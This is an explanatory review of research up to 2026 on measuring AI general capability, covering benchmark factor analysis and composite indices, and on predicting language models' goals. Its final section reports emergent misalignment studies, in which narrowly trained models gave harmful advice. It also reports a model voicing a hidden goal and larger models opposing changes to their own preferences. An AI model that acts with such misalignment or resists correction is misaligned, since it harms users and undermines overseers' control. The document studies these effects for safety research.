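Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of AGI. A system has this if it can learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills, not by how many it already has. They argue that a definition based on existing skills, such as OpenAI's aim of outperforming people "at most economically valuable work", would require testers to keep up with a growing list of tasks.

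They expect specialised systems to reach this goal first, because resources are limited and training a system on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each. AlphaFold, for example, became very good at predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers concentrated on that problem. They therefore advise against using the same AI to predict protein shapes and fold laundry. But they also count a large model as specialised if it sends different questions to different parts of itself. If a single model became the best at both jobs this way, they could say that it confirmed their view, so it isn't clear what result would count against them.

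They also doubt that systems that produce text one piece at a time can handle long tasks, because errors build up. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of 100 faultless steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and the chance of 1,000 is about 0.004%. This calculation assumes that a model never corrects a mistake. METR has measured steady growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, which suggests that they often correct their mistakes.

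Comparing systems by learning speed still requires weighting the tasks. If one system learns chess in an hour and Portuguese in a week, and another does the reverse, their ranking depends on which task matters more. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the list to useful tasks but leave open what makes a task useful. Their goal needs no weights, though, because a system that could learn to beat people at every task people can do would, once it had learned, rank above them under any weighting. LeCun denies that general intelligence exists, yet the goal he proposes is close to the superintelligence that CITP defended against Kelly.

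### Ten abilities and three averages

Hendrycks and colleagues do use humans as the standard, because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence that they recognise. They took their ten abilities from a theory that grew out of Carroll's three levels, and adapted tests that psychologists give to people. A well-educated adult would score 10 on each ability. They scored two of OpenAI's models as follows:

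| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total out of 100 | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities and the same on three, so no choice of positive weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The method of averaging affects only how far each model seems to be from a person.

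The geometric mean that Fourati calculated for GPT-5 is easy to reproduce. Written as fractions, the nine scores above zero multiply to 0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.00726. Fourati replaces the zero for storing memories with one in a million, which brings the product down to 0.00000000726. Its tenth root is 0.15, or 15%. (He reports 16% because he starts from a slightly higher total of 58.)

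He also considers what would happen if the score for storing memories rose from 0 to 3. The effect depends heavily on the number that replaces the zero:

| Method | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 3 for storing memories |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean, zero replaced by 1 in 100 | 39% | 54% |
| Geometric mean, zero replaced by 1 in a million | 15% | 54% |
| Geometric mean, zero replaced by 1 in a billion | 8% | 54% |

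The same improvement adds 3 points under one method and 46 under another. The replacement number is supposed to represent the smallest competence a test could detect, but no test result determines it.

Fourati's preferred score averages over a range of methods, from the plain average to the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight than the geometric mean. GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. He finds it encouraging that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on the second edition of Chollet's ARC puzzles. But percentages on different tests have no common unit, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

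The argument for penalizing gaps in ability is that abilities depend on one another. The American patient Henry Molaison shows how far this is true of people. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He scored above average on intelligence tests but needed care for the rest of his life. Whether his memory loss was a bottleneck depends on whether the goal was to do well on such tests or to live independently.

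Neither average can show that a machine is ahead of people, because 10 is the highest possible score. A machine that could solve famous open problems in mathematics would get the same 10 as GPT-5. The AGI score therefore measures how much a machine still lacks by human standards, not how close it is to superintelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that a machine with an uneven profile fails this definition however strong its best abilities are. The definition also leaves unclear whether a machine that acts only when prompted could qualify.

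### What people could still do better in late 2026

Chilson and Schwitzgebel predicted in February 2026 that people would probably keep some advantages over AI for as long as the two have different architectures. Such advantages soon seemed unlikely in mathematics. In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that the proof alarmed many people in the AI industry.

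The results on open research problems were less one-sided. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine AI agents each wrote 15 papers on such problems. Almost all the scores were zero under strict grading, which required a paper to pass every check. But 128 of the 135 papers lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan written before the tests began, so most would have failed however good their science was. Agents from companies that keep their models private met the requirements on originality and use of earlier literature in 61 of 90 cases. GPT-6 Astra passed every check on honest reporting in 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the other agents never did.

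Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verifiable results and open-ended ones. They cite *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which agents wrote two papers on subjects that human researchers had also studied. Those researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and complained of poorly motivated experiments and dense prose. One agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers may not have been neutral, since they had worked on the same questions.

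METR found a similar gap with different tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. According to a contrary analysis they mention, AI's judgment about experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts.

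Some results don't fit a simple division between verifiable and open-ended tasks, because a result that is easy to check may still be hard to achieve. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave agents the clear numerical target of matching the gains from a new training method that human researchers had devised. The best attempt achieved 15% of those gains. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

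So people still had some advantages in late 2026, as Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel had all predicted. But this was a safe prediction, because the list of possible tasks is endless and people need to stay ahead on only a few. Naming the tasks in advance would be riskier and more informative.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel may also be wrong to attribute the human advantages to architecture. Developers have made much of their progress by rewarding models for answers that a computer can check, and good judgment is harder to check this way. If the human advantages come from this training method, they could disappear when someone finds a better way to reward judgment, even if the architecture stays the same.

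## Whether one factor governs the abilities of language models, 2023 to 2026

Better training might improve only a model's judgment, or it might improve many abilities at once. The second is more likely if models that do well at one task also do well at others. Since 2023, researchers have looked for this pattern with factor analysis, the method psychologists apply to human test scores.

AI models take the place of people, and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) take the place of tests. The researcher makes a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. If roughly the same models score highest on every benchmark, a single factor can summarise most of the variation in scores.

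Models differ from human test-takers in ways that affect the correlations. Krakauer points out that they aren't a random sample from a population, because developers design each one to improve on its predecessors. Different models learn from overlapping internet text, and developers often aim for high scores on the same benchmarks that researchers later analyse. Many models are near-copies of one another. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public website and excluded all but 591, mainly because the rest were too similar to other models.

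### One factor, three or eight

In an early analysis of 29 language models on 27 tasks, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors that explained 82% of the variation: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, so training that improves one ability may harm another. However, with hardly more language models than tasks, the three-factor model fitted the data poorly.

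Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor in their larger sample. All 66 correlations among their 12 tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. One factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation.

Part of the difference comes from the reliability of the tests. Models don't get tired or nervous, and some of their tests had thousands of questions, so the typical reliability was 0.97. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of human intelligence tests at 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation to about 0.6 for humans and to 0.75 for models, which removes nearly half of the difference.

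The tests were also similar. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and none tested spatial ability. Even so, one factor didn't fit the scores well enough, so Ilić and Gignac added a second, weaker factor for knowledge and reading. They leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, which is skill at what the models have already learned.

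*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports eight factors. On seven of them, the best models were fairly small, with training that closely matched the skill. But its technique keeps factors uncorrelated, which tends to divide a general ability among them. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) used the same technique on individual questions from six benchmarks and found three factors: quantitative reasoning, procedural common sense, and resistance to misconceptions. Each factor drew mainly on questions from a different benchmark, so the factors may partly reflect how each benchmark's questions are worded and scored.

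Language models seem to specialize by subject much less than one might expect. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, gave 29 models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many academic fields. One general factor dominated, and the subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the leading components. In a simulation with the same number of models, their method detected clearly distinct subject abilities, though it could have missed small differences. Human professors would surely have produced a very different result, with each doing best in their own field.

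An analysis can also include both general and specific abilities, as Carroll's hierarchy does for people. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (October 2026) gives each of 4,272 models an overall score and separate scores for 56 subjects, based on their answers to 13,232 MMLU questions.

Safety benchmarks are an exception to the positive manifold. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three factors. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.77. A cautious model does well on the first kind of test and badly on the second, whatever its intelligence, because these tests partly measure a model's tendencies rather than its abilities.

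### Old models and new ones

Mixing models from different years can make unrelated skills correlate. Suppose that eight models have these scores for coding and translation:

| 2023 model | Coding | Translation | 2025 model | Coding | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | E | 60 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 40 | F | 60 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 20 | G | 80 | 60 |
| D | 40 | 40 | H | 80 | 80 |

Within each year, the two skills have a correlation of zero, and the first principal component accounts for 50% of the variation, the minimum possible with two tests. In the pooled group of eight, the correlation is 0.8 and the first component accounts for 90%. The newer models are better at both skills, so the pooled correlation is real, but it reflects progress between 2023 and 2025. Someone choosing between two models from the same year couldn't use their coding ability to predict which one translates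 better.

Krakauer therefore divided models by release date and analysed each group separately, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and coding:

| Release period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last group includes reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that models began to specialise when these arrived. But the group held only four models, so a single unusual one can change the result a great deal. Four models can differ along at most three components, so the first must account for at least a third of the variation. The best models were also close to full marks on some of these benchmarks, which leaves only small differences to correlate.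 When Krakauer instead added each new model to all the earlier ones, the first component always accounted for more than 90% of the variation.

In a set of 19 models and five benchmarks, removing the trend over release dates lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. So even among models of about the same age, those that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest.

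Krakauer finds more evidence of specialisation in the variation in scores that remains after removing the first component. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks become negative, and the average is −0.24. This is mostly a result of the calculation, because the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component and removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. A model that is then above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others, which by itself produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pattern of the correlations is more informative than their average. Two benchmarks of difficult mathematics and science remain positively correlated, as do one of school arithmetic and one of coding.

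Model size, like release date, can strengthen the correlations between tasks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks, most of them puzzles of logic, language or common sense. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and larger models tended to score higher on it. After Kearns adjusted for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

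Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for the size of the language model. But a change in the scale of the scores, not the adjustment for size, seems to have split the general factor into three. The statistical model that includes size also stretches the scale near the floor and ceiling, and its three factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Another of Kearns's models stretches the scale but leaves size out, and its three main factors account for nearly the same shares, at 41%, 37% and 14%.

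*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) adjusted for models' release dates rather than their sizes, which the developers of many leading models don't publish. Zhu took scores on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard in July 2026. The 96 entries included some models more than once, at different effort settings. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation, and standard rules for choosing the number of factors kept only one. Adjusting for release date lowered the main factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few entries the true change could be anything from a small rise to a fall of 33 percentage points.

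Zhu then hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other 11. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation and a set of three factors explained 81%. Methods based on decision trees gave the opposite result, but they predicted the scores less accurately overall. A single number thus captures most of the differences between current models, and a few more numbers seem to add a little.

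### Deep and contingent worlds

The research group Epoch AI found similar agreement across 17 benchmarks. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of models was 0.73, and it was nearly as high for benchmarks in different fields as for those in the same field. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks tend to correlate more strongly when they cover models from many years.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written in late 2025, the first principal component accounts for about half of the variation in models' benchmark scores. The second component is barely larger than random data would produce. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were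 all from OpenAI. Many benchmark scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, so the data may look more orderly than the full results would.

The large first component has two explanations. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, and a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, just as Spearman's and Thomson's theories predict the same correlations between human tests.

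Epoch AI considers the second component weak evidence for a contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further work. The heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world, since developers in a deep world would need such data less. The success of small, specialised models in *From Benchmarks to Skills* suggests the same.

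Enlarging a language model isn't aimed at any particular skill, so if it improves many skills, they must have something in common. Among Ilić and Gignac's models, the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training, had a correlation of 0.54 with the general factor. This is evidence for a common basis, but developers may also give larger models more and better training data, and most of the gain came below about ten billion parameters. Early language models are clearer evidence, because they learned only to predict ordinary web text yet overtook specialised systems at many language tasks.

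Epoch AI proposes testing models on an unusual task that no developer has trained them to do. If their scores still follow the general component, that would favour a deep world. But outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure that a task is new to it. A developer could run a more direct test by training copies of the same model on different skills and measuring how much each copy improves at the skills it wasn't trained on.

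The answer matters for forecasts. In a deep world, progress in coding would also bring progress in medicine or law. In a contingent world, models could still become very good at everything, but only as long as developers kept paying for each improvement.

### From one index to four axes

The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a single dimension is good enough. It combines scores on dozens of benchmarks and can compare models that took different ones, using this formula:

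expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above that difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above should score 88%. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes this method of combining benchmarks as an early attempt.

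The index does not work well for comparing people with models, because no single order of difficulty fits both. Most people find the puzzles in Chollet's ARC test easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles. A September 2026 extension of the index therefore gives every test-taker four scores and includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The extension predicts held-out benchmark scores much better than a single axis does.

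The leading models scored above every human group on the axis for scientific knowledge. On the axis for abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average adults but not experts. On the axis for long practical tasks, they were about level with skilled non-specialists. People scored highest on the fourth axis, for older question-answering tests, but nobody had given most of those tests to the latest models.

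These rankings depend heavily on assumptions, because only 6% of the table's cells contain scores. Getting a stable answer requires assuming that each new release in a family is probably better than the last. The statistical model also constrains experts to be at least as good as skilled non-specialists on all four axes, so the experts' dominance is not a finding. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs settled on a second solution, which fits the data equally well but puts the leading models below the average adult on abstract puzzles.

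### Rating the tasks

The ADeLe Team, whose method appeared in *Nature* in 2026, thinks factor analysis is poorly suited to AI. An ability shows up as a factor only if test-takers differ in it. If every model of one generation can write grammatical English, or none can remember last week's conversation, factor analysis will miss that ability. The structure of human abilities is stable over decades, but new models replace old ones within months, which may be why different studies have found one, two or three factors.

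ADeLe instead starts with the tasks, using written rubrics to rate how much each question demands of 18 abilities, including attention, several kinds of reasoning, and knowledge of particular sciences. A model's profile then shows how its success rate falls as each demand rises. Adding another model doesn't change this profile, but it can change every model's position on an index like Epoch AI's.

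Matching a model's profile to a question's demands predicts whether the model will answer correctly. Across 15 models, this method scored between 0.73 and 0.85 on kinds of task it was not trained on. The score is the probability that the method rates a question the model got right as more likely to be answered correctly than one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. None of the 15 models is newer than early 2025, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that the method needs updating for newer models and agents.

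The ADeLe Team also used its ratings to compare the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to test with the abilities each benchmark did test. The highest overlap was 40%, and nine benchmarks had none. If tests with different names mostly demand the same knowledge and reasoning, their scores will correlate for that reason alone. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses about 14 million answers from 1,000 models to relate the difficulty of each MMLU question to features of its wording.

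The ADeLe Team considers it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three abilities and also that their abilities are jagged. But a factor that accounts for two-thirds of the variation leaves a third for individual strengths and weaknesses, which is enough to make models' abilities jagged. ADeLe describes minds in more detail than a single factor does, but ranking them would still require deciding how much weight to give each of its 18 abilities.

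### Capability without equal units

Even a perfect ranking of models wouldn't show how far apart they are. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has equal units, so claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down have no firm basis. Epoch AI says its scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the S-shaped curve in Epoch's formula creates those equal steps. If three models score 50%, 73% and 88% on the same benchmark, the curve makes the two gaps equal, but a straight line would make the first about one and a half times as large as the second. Lewis cites a comparison in which a straight line cut off at the top and bottom fitted the benchmark data as well as the curve did.

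METR's measure has real units, since it gives the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The figure was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. But the same step is only 1.3 doublings, compared with more than eight between a one-minute task and Opus 4.5. Lewis favours something like counting in doublings, because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty. Minutes are still the natural unit for someone who pays workers by the hour.

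New benchmarks can also distort the scale. Epoch AI's index and METR's measure both show progress speeding up in 2024, but their agreement may not be independent confirmation. Reasoning models and many new reasoning benchmarks arrived at about the same time, and benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Lewis suggests that testers had started to measure what the new models were best at. He admits that the evidence is far from conclusive, since the same pattern would appear if progress really had sped up and the newer benchmarks happened to separate models more sharply.

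Lewis thinks a single axis of intelligence is easier to defend than any units for measuring along it, at least within one kind of mind. Because human brains are similar to one another, people differ along a common axis, and the same is true of language models. But he expects the two axes to correlate poorly, so a test that ranks people well would be much less informative about models, and vice versa. He imagines a bat scientist describing humans as having "astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar".

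## Predicting the goals and conduct of language models, 2022 to 2026

We can know what a language model is able to do without knowing what it will try to do, and there are two rival ways to forecast its goals. If AI developers are in effect drawing minds from a vast design space, as Yudkowsky imagined, most of those minds should have goals that seem alien to us. But language models learn by imitating human writing, so they may instead behave like the people and characters in it. Both forecasts could be right, since most possible minds could have alien goals even if training tends to produce humanlike ones.

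### The persona view

Developers make a chatbot in two stages. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. During post-training, developers use example conversations and rewards to turn it into a helpful assistant.

Conjecture's essay *Simulators* (2022) argues that a model trained only to predict text doesn't seem to have goals of its own, but will simulate a character who does if given the right prompt. Shanahan and two colleagues developed this distinction between model and character in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). A model that has learned from every kind of human behavior can play unpleasant characters, but they deny that a hidden schemer is choosing which ones to play. With a chatbot, they write, "it is role-play all the way down". They add that the difference between playing an agent and being one matters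 less once the chatbot can take actions such as sending emails.

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic apply the idea to finished chatbots such as Anthropic's own Claude. They argue that post-training refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. If they are right, developers can predict the effects of training by asking what sort of person would give the response they reward, because the Assistant should become more like that person. For example, training a chatbot to deny knowing its confidential instructions should make it more willing to lie in general, but training it to say it can't share them should not.

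Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from behavior that developers had no reason to teach. Claude sometimes writes about "our ancestors" when explaining human biology. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about rogue AI, so even a goal that looks alien can come from human writing.

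Other behavior doesn't resemble that of any likely character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered no, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited skill at portraying the Assistant, much as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a character who does. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the persona view hard to refute, because humanlike behavior counts as support and almost any other behavior can be attributed to poor portrayal.

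They are also unsure how much of the model's behavior the Assistant character explains. One view is that the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. The opposite view is that the model is an alien creature, nicknamed the shoggoth, that wears the character as a mask. One of their experiments counts against the simplest version of the operating-system view, because the Assistant's preferences affected text that was supposed to be the user's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message at the point where the user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, one that Claude tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid. In one version, it wrote the result that selected the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions it usually favored the preferred task, while the same model before post-training gave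 each result about a 50% chance.

### One bad habit

Stronger evidence for the persona view comes from models trained on one kind of bad behavior. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some that told users to electrocute themselves. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this effect, called emergent misalignment, did not appear when the training code was secure or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational.

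The persona view explains the difference. Someone who slips security flaws into other people's code is probably careless or malicious, but someone who writes flawed code for a lesson is being helpful. Still, the result surprised researchers, so the persona view explained it after the fact rather than predicting it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on any of the sets of bad advice made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the matching sets of good advice did not. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. The absurd advice more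 often led to satirical answers, as one would expect if it suggested a joking character rather than a malicious one.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the model. They separated its internal activity into 2.1 million patterns, picked out the roughly 1,000 that had grown most and tested what each did. Strengthening one of these, which they call the "toxic persona" pattern, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Marks and colleagues note that this pattern is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Such patterns seem to form early, since *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted similar ones from the early part of pre-training and found that they still changed the behavior of the finished chatbot.

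Domingues and colleagues tested whether some models are more susceptible than others. They trained eight models on each of 13 narrow datasets, then measured eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. Their score is the share of the remaining room for bad behavior that the training filled:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

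If a model deceived people in 60% of tests before training and 80% afterwards, the shift would be 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The averages were:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 14 | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0.220 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.197 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.001 |

Size didn't predict susceptibility, but architecture may have mattered in one case. Qwen3.8 is a hybrid that uses full attention, the usual way of combining information from different parts of a text, in only 16 of its 64 layers. The training method couldn't adjust the mechanism that replaces attention in the other 48. The bad habit may therefore not have reached enough of the model, so its apparent resistance may not mean that it is better behaved. Ministral's high score may also partly reflect lost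 ability, since its results on ordinary tests fell by nearly seven percentage points.

Like a composite score for intelligence, a single misalignment rate can hide differences that separate measurements would show. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of trained models that had identical misalignment rates on an older eight-question test. In 68% of these pairs, the two models' shifts differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behavior.

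In these experiments, training history predicted conduct much better than capability did, as ways of life often did for ravens and octopuses. But the training was unusual. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an objection that training on one narrow subject is an unrealistic substitute for full training, and that researchers should mix in harmless examples. The effect is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

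### When rewards replace imitation

Human characters may become a poorer guide to how language models behave as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. The goal such a program pursues does not come from any character in a text.

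*How does reinforcement learning affect models*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that a little reinforcement learning may only select among a model's existing characters, while a lot would favor any strategy that earned rewards, whether or not a person would use it. The essay's main evidence is that heavily trained models' written reasoning can become harder for people to read. But this doesn't necessarily mean the models have strange goals, since a mathematician's private notes can be unreadable too.

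*I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* gives a more detailed argument in a discussion with readers. Suppose a model usually reasons about as well as a very clever person, and developers reward only its best attempts. Human writing contains hardly any reasoning that good, so training would weaken the parts of the model that predict human writing and strengthen new ones. A reader replied that the new parts would mostly contain skills, such as mathematics, which the model would use for whatever goal a user set, while its motives would still come from human characters. The reader was more worried that rewarding relentless focus might lead the model to behave like the relentless machines of science fiction.

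Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for bad answers without showing it any examples of them. The model became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". This slightly supports the persona view, because rewards alone led the model to a familiar kind of villain. But the experiments used little training compared with what developers use to build a leading model, so they can't show what happens at that scale. Marks and colleagues say they did not find the persona view less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression rather than a measurement.

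Models can also talk like people but make different choices. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people and models chose their own goals while learning a task, and the models chose differently from the people. Telling the models to act like a human participant made little difference. The gap also remained when the names of the goals and actions were replaced with nonsense words, so the wording of the task probably didn't cause it.

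### Similar pictures of the world

Capable minds might all come to understand the world in the same way. A neural network turns each picture or piece of text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and two items count as close if their lists are similar. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reported that as vision models and language models get larger, their representations increasingly match in which items are close, even though the two kinds of model learn from different data. Huh and colleagues suggest that both are approaching the same statistical model of reality, because pictures and words are different views of one world.

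*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of this agreement comes from how researchers measure it. Many measures compare whole sets of representations at once, and unrelated models score higher on them by chance when each representation is a longer list of numbers. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Comparing two 24-layer models this way gives 576 chances of a good match, and comparing two 48-layer models gives 2,304. Larger models can therefore look more alike even if they have nothing in common.

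To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that captions no longer matched their pictures, and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, the trend in measures of overall similarity largely disappeared. Each item's nearest neighbors were still similar across models, but its distances from them were not.

Even the agreement about neighbors may be coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that it fell substantially when the comparison grew from about 1,000 items to millions. Two models can easily match a dog picture to the only other dog among 1,000 pictures, but among millions they have to choose the same dog from many. The paper also found that newer models did not follow the earlier trend of stronger language models agreeing more with vision models.

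Later work has tried to establish when models' representations should agree. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained models will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if their data show the same world and their training pairs link the same states of that world. A rotation changes the numbers in a representation but not the distances between its points. Ordinary language models match vision models only partly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that, on a different measure, existing language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation, so whether they agree still depends on what researchers compare.

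In the original results, more capable models were more similar to each other, even across different architectures and kinds of data. The later tests support only a weaker, more local version of that finding. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that even genuine agreement wouldn't prove the models had found a single underlying reality, since they might have learned the same accidental correlations.

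Minds that agree about the world may still disagree about what to do in it. A doctor and a poisoner, for example, may know the same facts about arsenic. If all capable models had identical representations, that would support the idea of a single route to understanding, but it would not be evidence against the orthogonality thesis.

### Preferences that fit a ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models directly which of two outcomes they would prefer. They drew the pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and presented each pair in both orders. They then checked for circular preferences, like those of Manheim's chocolate buyer. If the models had answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would have been circular, but in the largest models fewer than 1% were.

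More capable models also had preferences more like one another's. Mazeika and colleagues think this is probably because the models learned from overlapping text. If so, capability predicts how consistent a model's preferences are, but training history explains what they are. An equally capable model trained on another civilization's writing might have preferences that were just as consistent but very different.

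Two of their findings bear on Bostrom's prediction that many agents will seek the same means. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own preferences, as he would expect of agents that protect their goals. But they also tended to be more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. Both findings come from answers to questions about imaginary outcomes, and a model may not act on its answers.

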